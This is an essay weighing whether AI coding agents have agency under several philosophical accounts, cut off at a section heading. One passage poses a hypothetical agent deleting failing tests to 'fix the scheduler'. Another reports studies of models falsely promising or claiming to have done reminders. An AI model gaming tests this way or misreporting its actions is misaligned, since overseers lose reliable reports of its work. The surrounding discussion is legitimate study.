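# Whether current AI systems are agents, and whether choices confined to one session count as agency

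## What a session is and why it raises a question about agency

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one in which things merely happen, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers apply the words to people and to many animals. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) gives the example that it can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. Computer scientists usually use a looser definition, and call a system an agent if it perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. By that definition, the AI products that write code or operate a web browser are clearly agents. Whether they are agents in the philosophers' sense is still disputed, and part of the dispute is about how they run. Most of them are built on a language model, a neural network that continues text. The network does not normally change while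 people use it, so unless other software keeps notes, the model has no record of a finished task the next time it is used.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The text the model can read at a given step is its context. In one forward pass, the network uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

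Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. A customer-service system has the context "refund order please" and a vocabulary of just four tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. Their scores come out at 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

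$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the operator chooses the temperature $T$. At $T = 1$ the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 increases the first probability to 0.869, and raising $T$ to 2 reduces it to 0.453.

Code called the decoder then picks the next token. It may always take the most probable one, or it may draw at random, in which case this system escalates about one refund request in five. The decoder adds the token to the context, and the network runs again on the longer text. This process produces both one-word answers and ten-page plans. If the weights, the context, the numerical details of the computation and the state of the random-number generator are all fixed, the same text comes out every time.

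Some of the debate is about the random draw in this process. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". That seems right, but it does not settle whether these systems choose, because a decoder that always takes the top token can produce a plan without any random draw. So if these systems choose anything, the choice has to lie in how the scores depend on the context over many steps.

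Papers differ on what a language model carries from one token to the next. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) holds that a language model, unlike a traditional software agent, has no state that changes as it runs. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) treats the same process as a sequence of states, in which the state is the key-value cache (intermediate results that the software keeps for each earlier token), the sampled token is the action, and a fixed rule gives the next state. The disagreement is mostly about whether the growing text counts as part of the system. The weights stay the same, so the state changes only if the text is included, and software can discard the cache and recompute it from the two. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and describes the network as carrying beliefs and intentions forward from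 token to token, which would amount to psychological continuity over time. Information does travel forward, but the mechanism doesn't settle whether any of it counts as intention.

### How a harness turns text into work

A model by itself only emits text. What lets it edit files and run programs is a harness, the ordinary software around it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

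1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the folder in use and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists files.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and sends the whole text back.
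4. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool request.

In Codex, one user message can set off hundreds of tool calls, and one of the built-in tools only updates a written plan. Codex resends the history with each request, so the server does not have to store anything between them. By the fortieth tool call, the model's input therefore includes the previous thirty-nine calls and their results.

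That text cannot grow forever, since every model has a maximum context length. Past a certain threshold, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the old items with a shorter list. The model can therefore lose access to details from early in a task while the task is still running. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a different arrangement, in which a full log is stored outside the context and the harness can fetch passages from it. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

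A session is one run of this kind. It begins with a prompt, accumulates a record of text and tool results, and ends when that record closes. The continuous record is what makes it a single session. In Anthropic's system, the harness and the container that runs the code can both fail and be replaced partway through without starting a new session.

### A repair, a thermostat and a single answer

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a delivery-scheduling program that keeps failing its tests because some deliveries come out a day late. The agent reads the code, writes a four-step plan, decides that the function that reads dates is at fault, and rewrites it. At the eighteenth tool call, the tests fail as before, and the output shows that the original function had been returning correct dates. The agent writes that its diagnosis was wrong, restores the old function, drafts a new plan, and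 traces the fault to a time-zone conversion in another file. After forty tool calls, the tests pass. The agent sends the user a two-line message and the session closes. Nobody has set up any storage, so later sessions will have no record of this work.

Programmers casually use verbs like "plan", "settle" and "diagnose" for such runs. The dispute is about whether those verbs apply literally, and two simpler systems help to show why it is hard to resolve.

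A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room gets colder than that and off when it gets warmer. The setting and the current reading explain everything it does. A chat model that answers a single question, such as what the capital of Mongolia is, produces a few tokens and stops. It may have the same weights as the coding agent, and it also reads its own output as it writes, but it gets no results from the world and has no occasion to change course. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree. They see very little of it in a motion-sensitive light switch, which is similar to a thermostat, and they place tool-using systems that form and carry out sub-plans above chatbots that only react to prompts.

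The coding agent's nineteenth tool call looks different from anything the thermostat does, because we can't explain why the agent turned to the time-zone code without mentioning what it had tried before and how that went. But the agent is also like the thermostat in that its call came from a fixed mechanism, in this case the model's weights, and a present input. The failed attempt affected the call only because that input included text about it.

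### What is lost when the session closes

| | At the next token | At the next tool call | In the next session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cached intermediate results | kept | kept or recomputed | gone |
| The plan, the tool results and the model's own earlier text | in the context | in the context, whole or in summary | gone, unless something stores them and reads them back |
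| The edited files | as the agent left them | as the agent left them | as the agent left them |

The repaired program survives, and a later session that opens it will find the fix, much as it would find one made by a human programmer. That session will have no record of the discarded diagnosis, the reason for discarding it, or the fact that the same system did the work. If a similar bug appears tomorrow, the agent may well blame the date function again.

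Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, ran agents through 97 simulated banking tasks four times each. Without a memory store, the success rate stayed flat across the four attempts because nothing from one attempt was available to the next. All three work for a company that makes memory stores, but this finding follows from the set-up and does not depend on their product.

The session boundary also matters for promises. For *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow morning, and gave them to models that had no tools and no information about how they ran. Four fairly small open-weight models promised something that could not happen, or reported it as already done, in 45.9% of their responses. A frontier model did so in 4.4%. A chatbot without tools that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" will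 not run tomorrow unless the user writes again. So the words "I will" are weak evidence of a commitment, at least one that extends beyond the session. They don't settle whether the plan in the repair example committed the agent to anything during those forty calls.

### The argument

These facts suggest an argument that current AI systems are not agents at all:

1. Agency requires action that issues from a system's own cumulative history.
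2. Current AI systems choose only within a session and carry nothing forward from it.
3. So current AI systems respond to contexts and do not act.

A cumulative history is a record or trace of a system's past choices and their results. It builds up across sessions and shapes what the system does later.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend premise (1), holding that what an agent does must relate back to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. A single-celled organism fails their test because its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on the dispositions of its kind. The same point might apply to a model whose weights are identical in every copy, and they conclude that language models are not yet agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives an engineering version of the premise by including persistence in its definition of agency.

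The clearest support for premise (2) comes from Anthropic, which sells these systems. It writes that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that, as a result, a model that gives harmful advice in one session neither remembers doing so in the next nor has any commitment to putting it right.

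The conclusion is only about agency. Intelligence is separate, since AlphaFold predicts protein structures without taking any action, while a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to anchor has some claim to being an agent, according to Chai and Railton. Consciousness is also separate, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately leave it out of their conditions for agency. Moral responsibility requires more than agency, because a cat that pushes a glass off the table acts but deserves no blame.

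One of three ways to answer the argument is to deny that agency needs a cumulative history. The coding agent worked toward a goal, gave up an approach because it failed, and finished the job. On some accounts of agency that is enough, even if nothing carries over after the session. The agent also had something that looks like a short history, since by the nineteenth tool call its context already held its plan, its failed attempt and the test results. A defender of premise (1) therefore has to explain why a history should count only if it outlasts the session.

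Another answer is that premise (2) is false, and it is false if it is meant to cover every system now in use. Anthropic offers a tool that lets its models write notes to files for later sessions, and the language agents in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) have files that record their beliefs, desires, plans and observations. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several ways of carrying something forward, including being able to resume a paused task, remembering past encounters and keeping learned skills. But the agent in the repair example had no persistent memory, so this answer does not help in its case. *Always-On Agents* (2026) even treats a system that carries state across tasks as a different kind of system from one that resets. A bolder version of the answer is that training gives a model a past of a sort, and training certainly shapes what a model does. *Irresponsible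 Counselors* accepts this but argues that this past is scattered across datasets, weights and company policies, with no single autobiographical record. It is not obvious that such a past is the system's own.

Another option is to accept the conclusion, and Keshet accepts something close to it for different reasons. Keshet holds that the kind of agency responsibility requires depends on states that mean something to the system itself and on a capacity to take actions as one's own, and that language models have neither. A store of notes would not change that judgment. But anyone who accepts the conclusion because of premises (1) and (2) has to allow that a folder of notes might be the difference between responding and acting. They also have to explain the repair, in which a plan failed, a better one replaced it and the program now works, without saying that the system did any of it.

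## Agency as the pursuit of goals

Many accounts of agency do not depend on a system's history. On these accounts, a system is an agent if it steers toward some outcomes rather than others, so the coding agent in the repair example qualifies if it was steering toward a program that passes its tests. The accounts differ on what counts as steering, and on some of them a thermostat is an agent.

### The intentional stance

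The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a thing really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well, whatever its internal structure. Taking this stance means assuming that the thing is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Stephen Stich points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object qualifies if treating it as rational is a useful way to predict it.

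Dennett accepted that we can take the intentional stance toward a thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett describes such an explanation, in which the thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. This predicts the thermostat's behavior correctly every time, but anyone who knows how the switch works could make the same prediction without mentioning wants. By contrast, knowing that the repair agent "wants" the tests to pass lets us predict that it will read the failing test and undo a fix that didn't help, and in practice nobody could make those predictions by working through billions of weights by hand.

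This seems to make agency depend on how much the observer can compute. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett argues that Martians who could predict everything humans do from physics alone would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that are visible only from the intentional stance. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, on the Alignment Forum, concludes instead that nothing is or isn't really an agent, including humans. Dennett's view is easier to defend, because if the coding agent would have reached a working program from many different starting bugs, that is a fact about the agent and doesn't depend on the observer.

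### Adapting to consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does given what it observes, if its actions had different effects. A firm, for example, would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. They argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to make something an agent, using the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as something trying to do so would, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

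"Discovering Agents" illustrates its test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and because of ice the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it will start heading left if it is an agent. To check that the mouse changes direction to get the cheese, the experimenter can also make its moves have no effect on where it ends up. The mouse should then stop responding to changes in the cheese's location.

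A thermostat alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because if its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes after training.

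I think the definition can include the repair agent, even though a language model's weights are frozen too. On a strict reading, the adaptation happens in training, so the repair agent is not an agent. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if told that their actions had new consequences, and they note that ordinary language is an easy way to tell them. The same is true of a language model. If a capable coding agent reads in its instructions that the test command now deletes the folder, it will look for another way to run the tests. It may also find out for itself that its actions have new consequences, for instance when test results never change because its edits are going to the wrong place.

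Whether a system adapts within a session depends on whether we count the accumulated context as part of its decision rule or only as input to it. This choice also matters for systems with stored notes. If the context is part of the rule, tool calls can play the role of the mouse's repeated trials, and a session is long enough for the adaptation the definition requires. If the context is only input, the system is applying a single fixed policy to different inputs, but we could describe a person's afternoon of learning the same way, as one fixed rule applied to a growing stock of experience.

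### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It captures how much better we predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The calculation has three steps:

1. Write the goal as a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a value.
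2. For every level of success at that goal, find the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. Including every level means that a system can be goal-directed without being good at it.
3. Among these policies, take the one that best predicts what the system actually does, and compare it with a uniform guess.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

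$\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies from step 2. The sum runs over the decisions $D$. For each decision, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes the decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

Suppose a mouse that sees cheese on one side moves toward it 80% of the time, with a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-predicting policy also moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a coin flip's is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, because the score doesn't depend on whether a system promotes the outcome or prevents it.

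By the same arithmetic, a thermostat that always takes the single best action for the room's temperature scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. MEG therefore doesn't replace the test of Kenton and colleagues. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, and larger decision problems allow for more evidence. In their experiments on a small grid, the score fell as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because success at an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying.

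MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs gives little insight, because any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed toward doing exactly what it does. For the repair agent, the outcome would have to be something like whether the tests pass.

### Tests on language models

A weak model may be trying as hard as it can, and a strong one may be coasting. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from skill with the ratio

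$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the model would achieve if it fully used its own abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. If random stacking averages 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it actually averages 16.5 cm, its score is 0.75.

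$R_{\text{full}}$ is difficult to estimate. Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks and first tested each skill by itself, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements. They then ran 10,000 simulations of how well a model with those skills could do on a larger task. One task was to build the tallest two-block tower. Another was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Some versions of this second task had a 20% chance that an action went wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

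"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 for goal-directedness on at least some tasks, even with no more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The typical failure looks like carelessness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the job, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to bring scores up to 1.

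These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more durable result is that their ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the ratio depends on the model as well as the task. The method assumes that a small task takes less effort than a large one, and it covers only goals given in the prompt. A model trained to favor short answers may be pursuing brevity instead of the prompt's goal.

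Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes one step at a time. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. They suspect this comes from an association in the training data, since keys usually mean progress in games.

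They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a blurry map of the maze, and an average of 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. Many of the errors therefore look like competent pursuit of the goal with a poor picture of the maze. Probes could also predict the next move 66.5% of the time once the model had finished reasoning, against 25% by chance. However, altering the activity at a single layer didn't change the model's moves, but altering all layers at once did, so it remains unclear whether the decoded map guides the model.

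Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that measures that look only at behaviour have a further problem when the goal is vague. If the goal is "Fix the scheduler", for example, an agent that deletes the failing tests pursues one version of it very well. Both sets of experiments measured what a model did with its current task, and a model needs no record of earlier sessions to score well. Neither set examined goal drift, the loss of a goal over a long session.

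### Agency without intelligence

*AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023), treats language models as a new kind of agent, one without intelligence. Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. On this view, we can say that the coding agent repaired the program without claiming that it thought about time zones.

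Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, quotes Floridi's "We have liberated agency from intelligence" and objects that ChatGPT doesn't improve by itself, because firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct it. This objection is fair when applied to training but weaker when applied to a single session, since no engineer told the coding agent to give up on the date function.

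The harder problem for Floridi is to distinguish acting from merely having effects, as a flood does, without appealing to intention. In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, he required agents to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. This definition excludes floods and relies heavily on adaptation, as Kenton and colleagues do. But Wong (2025) objects that the literature on artificial agents, including Floridi's work, mostly assumes that these systems can act and never addresses how that is possible.

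### Accounts by degree

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung (2025) replaces the single question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of its agency on five dimensions. Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, means seeking out certain states in many situations and maintaining them against disturbance. Autonomy is acting without someone else's prompting and, at higher levels, relying on what one has learned. Efficacy is affecting the world without another's help, planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time, and intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on and revise its reasons.

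Dung doesn't score the thermostat or the repair agent, but the criteria give roughly these profiles:

| | Thermostat | Chat model answering one question | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | minimal: one state, one response | minimal: predicts text | clear: several routes to passing tests |
| Autonomy | runs unprompted, learns nothing | waits for a prompt | waits for a prompt, then works alone and learns within the session |
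| Efficacy | controls the heating | none without a human reader | edits files and runs programs |
| Planning | none | none shown | across forty tool calls |
| Intentionality | none | none shown | disputed |

The chat model is credited with some goal-directedness only because Dung holds that the goal of accurate text prediction is the best guide to what a sufficiently complex language model will do. The repair agent's intentionality is disputed. It wrote that its diagnosis was wrong and then changed course, which looks like revising a belief for a reason, but the written explanation may not describe the process that produced the change.

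Dung says that one system has more agency than another overall if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. Judged by what each system did, the thermostat surprisingly ranks above the chat model. But the dimensions are about abilities, and the chat model may have the same weights as the repair agent and an ability to plan that it doesn't need for a question about Mongolia. In that case, neither the thermostat nor the chat model ranks above the other, and much of the difference between the chat model and the repair agent comes from the harness.

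Chai and Railton's profile has seven dimensions: representing the environment and one's options, having goals, assigning expected values to those options, deciding between them, planning and self-monitoring, learning from surprises, and doing all this more or less independently. They argue that these capacities belong together because in combination they let a system pursue a goal over time as circumstances change. Learning is more important in their account than in Dung's. It means noticing that an outcome differs from what one expected and revising the expectation. The repair agent seems to have done this when the tests failed at its eighteenth call.

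Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a shorter list for regulators: how rigid a system's preferences are across tasks, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first approach fails. They hope to measure these properties from a model's internal activity, but haven't yet tested the method. Rigid preferences don't require memory of earlier sessions, because a model with fixed weights can bring the same preferences to each one.

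### Whether these definitions admit too much

*Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) quotes Poole and Mackworth's computer science textbook, which counts worms, thermostats, airplanes and countries as agents. If the coding agent is an agent in the same sense as a thermostat, a defender of premise (1) can reply that the dispute was about a different kind of agency.

Bennett proposes tightening the intentional stance with what he calls the unity condition. An animal gets food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single physiological mechanism explains all of those episodes without also covering the rest of its behaviour. The goal of getting food does unify them, so mentioning it adds to the explanation. A single simple mechanism already explains a thermostat's switching, so mentioning a goal adds nothing.

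The repair agent seems to pass this test. Reading files, rewriting a function, restoring it and changing a time-zone conversion have little in common except that they served the repair. The forward pass is a single mechanism that explains all of these steps, but it also explains poems and answers about Mongolia, so it doesn't explain what sets the steps of the repair apart as a group.

So the objection works against the bare intentional stance and against using MEG as a definition, which its inventors don't propose, but not against Kenton and colleagues, who exclude the thermostat. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, but then the adaptation comes from the designers. A defender of the repair agent can't argue the same way, because crediting the whole training process with agency would leave open whether the system in the session has any.

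### Degrees and the threshold

Another objection is that profiles can't be used to test the previous section's conclusion that current AI systems are not agents. However, Dung does say that a system that isn't even minimally goal-directed is not an agent. This low threshold excludes tables and pocket calculators but includes bacteria, chess programs and the repair agent. Anyone who wants a higher threshold has to argue for it on other grounds.

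Symons and Abumusab treat agency as a matter of degree because they think setting a threshold for it is unhelpful. The standard philosophical view, from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, ties agency to intentions. They think this view would exclude most current AI and raise awkward questions about infants and dolphins. Their main example is a crash involving a Tesla on autopilot. To divide the blame between the driver and the developers, investigators have to know which decisions the car made, and they can ask this without treating the car as a moral agent. The car's agency also varies with the setting. It may be very capable on a highway but unable to recognise what pedestrians in Lisbon expect when an ambulance needs to get through.

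This is a good reason to keep profiles but a weaker one to give up thresholds. Investigators can list what the car detected and controlled, millisecond by millisecond, without deciding whether it acted. Symons and Abumusab also rely on minimal conditions for being an agent, borrowed from work on simple organisms, so they lower the threshold rather than remove it.

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer, rather than being a quantity located in an individual. They point out that companies may gain from convincing the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the developer to the network. If so, a high score for the car could make the investigators' job harder. This is a reason to be careful about who assigns the scores, but it doesn't show that the repair agent and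 the thermostat are alike.

A profile can also include the kind of history that premise (1) requires. Chai and Railton list episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. On their account, a system that remembers nothing from earlier sessions scores lower than one that remembers them, but it can still be an agent. Defenders of premise (1) need the stronger claim that a system without a history of its own isn't acting at all when it pursues a goal, however well it scores on everything else.

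## Agency as self-maintenance

One way to defend that stronger claim is to ask whose goal a system pursues. A thermostat that lets the room get cold is unaffected, though the people in the room suffer, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food dies. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde build on this difference in *Defining Agency* (2009), where they define an agent as a system that keeps itself in existence and adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help it do so. They work in the enactive tradition, which holds that minds grow out of what living things do in their environments.

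### The three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues find that most definitions of an agent describe a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. They turn this description into three conditions and hold that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all of them.

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every boundary needed an observer to draw it, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on forever. This regress implies that some systems must define themselves, but not that every agent must, since a person could draw the boundary around a robot and the regress would stop with the person.

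Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its interaction with its surroundings. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical influence doesn't work well either, because someone diving into the sea and someone falling off a cliff move in nearly the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead for a change in the terms of the interaction:

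$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

$S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, but the last one breaks the symmetry because over some interval $T$ the system changes $p$, a part of those conditions. When the diver pushes off, a few muscle movements replace standing on rock with free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable.

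Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature, but an animal can fail to feed itself. Their examples show how a case can meet two of the conditions and still not be agency:

| Case | Individual | Source of the interaction | Norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell during passive osmosis | yes | no, ordinary physics drives it | yes, if the result helps the cell | no |
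| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no, the mother drives it | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

A bacterium's metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that makes its own components and the membrane that holds them together. Few of these reactions would continue without the membrane and the catalysts that other reactions supply, so the cell lasts only as long as it keeps working. That makes it an individual and gives it norms. Whether or not anyone observes it, sugar is good for the cell because it keeps the network going, and a chemical that breaks down the membrane is bad for the cell because it stops the network.

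The cell swims by rotating its flagella, and it can change how often they reverse direction. It detects only whether the concentration of sugar rises or falls over time, not that it is moving through space. By adjusting the reversals to these changes, it tends to end up where there is more sugar. The sugar then feeds the reactions that rebuild the cell, including the parts that let it swim.

The formal definition generalises this case. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on another, enables another, and would run down alone. The network needs certain environmental conditions, and it changes how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. This definition does not refer to chemistry, and Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise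 notes that the three conditions do not include being alive.

### From metabolism to habits

Many things people do have no benefit for their metabolism, and a hunger striker acts against it. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by giving habits the role that chemical reactions have in the cell. Suppose someone runs every morning. Each run strengthens the habit, which makes the next run more likely, and the habit fades if the runs stop. The running habit also supports other habits, such as going to bed early, which support it in turn. A missed run is then a failure by the standard of a way of life that running helped create, even if it doesn't affect the runner's survival.

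In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe a person as a mesh of such habits, formed through the person's own actions. A philosopher, for example, struggles over a sentence to make a paper good, and the paper matters as part of larger plans that help preserve the philosopher's identity. This version of the theory comes close to premise (1), since what people do now expresses an identity that their earlier actions built. It is less developed than the version about cells. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues wrote that researchers had hardly begun to explore self-maintenance in behaviour.

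### A language model and the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems and conclude that these systems are not agents. Their technical account covers GPT-3, a model from 2020, but the same objections would apply to a more capable model that ran in the same way.

They hold that a language model fails the individuality condition because people have to build, run and maintain it. It is even unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the weights that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. They add that a model's own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. Repairing the scheduler did not change the model's weights, whereas the same work would have changed a human programmer slightly, perhaps making them quicker to suspect a time zone error.

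This requirement also involves history, because a system's actions must help produce the system that acts next. Unlike premise (1), it doesn't require a record of past choices. A bacterium's past activity helped form its present structure, even if the bacterium remembers none of that activity. A folder of notes might not meet the requirement, because notes change what the model reads but not its weights. The requirement also doesn't clearly rule out the repair agent, because Barandiaran and Almendros make an exception for the model's outputs, which return to it as input. If the context is part of the system, the system did change during the repair.

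Normativity is the harder condition for a language model to meet. A model doesn't start to break down when it answers badly, and its developers chose the measure of error that training reduced. Barandiaran and Almendros call its output purpose-structured, because human purposes shaped the text it learned from, and purpose-bounded, because further training keeps the output within limits that make sense to people. They also claim that models don't recognise their mistakes unless someone prompts them.

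Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards come from the system itself. They answer no to both for language models, which they say can't judge their own outputs without outside signals. But needing an outside signal doesn't show that the repair agent couldn't evaluate its own behaviour, since it needed the test results in much the same way that the bacterium needs the sugar around it. The agent differs from the bacterium in its standards, which came from the user, who wanted the tests to pass. The agent's existence didn't depend on their passing.

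Human employees also work to other people's standards. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that norms can come from society, as long as the individual adopts them and is affected in some way by success or failure. The failed tests did affect what the repair agent did next. We might treat its session as a small self-sustaining network, since the model's output, the tool calls and the growing text all stop if one of them stops. But a successful repair ends the session, whereas a bacterium that feeds itself carries on. The agent's activity therefore wasn't adaptive in the sense the definition requires.

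Barandiaran and Almendros think language models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. They compare a model's response, once a prompt has started it, to rolling downhill along a fixed, if probabilistic, path. They concede that feeding output back as input gives the model some control over its course, as if it could reshape the slope on the way down. By the nineteenth tool call in the repair, much of the model's input is text it wrote or results it brought about.

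They still don't consider the asymmetry condition fully met, partly because the model has no norms of its own to guide its interaction. This seems to count the lack of norms twice, since in the 2009 paper a tremor meets the asymmetry condition without serving any norm. They would do better to rely on individuality, which Barandiaran and colleagues treat as a precondition for the other two conditions. Without an individual, nothing could be the source of the interaction.

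### The interlocutor automaton

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an interlocutor automaton. An automaton carries out long sequences of operations without human help, but doesn't define its own identity or norms. They use "interlocutor" to mean both a partner in conversation and a go-between that connects people with a huge body of written knowledge. They describe the model as a library that talks. The human user contributes much to the exchange by responding as if there were someone on the other side.

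They also distinguish actions, which an agent defines from within, from operations, which an outsider defines by their end state, and they use "task" for both. On this view, repairing the scheduler is a task that a programmer would perform as an action and the coding agent performs as an operation. If critics complain that those who deny agency can't explain the repair, they can reply that the system did it, in the sense in which a machine does things. They also accept that if "autonomous agent" only means an automatic system that is good at multi-step tasks, language models with the right extensions may already qualify.

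### Whether action needs self-production

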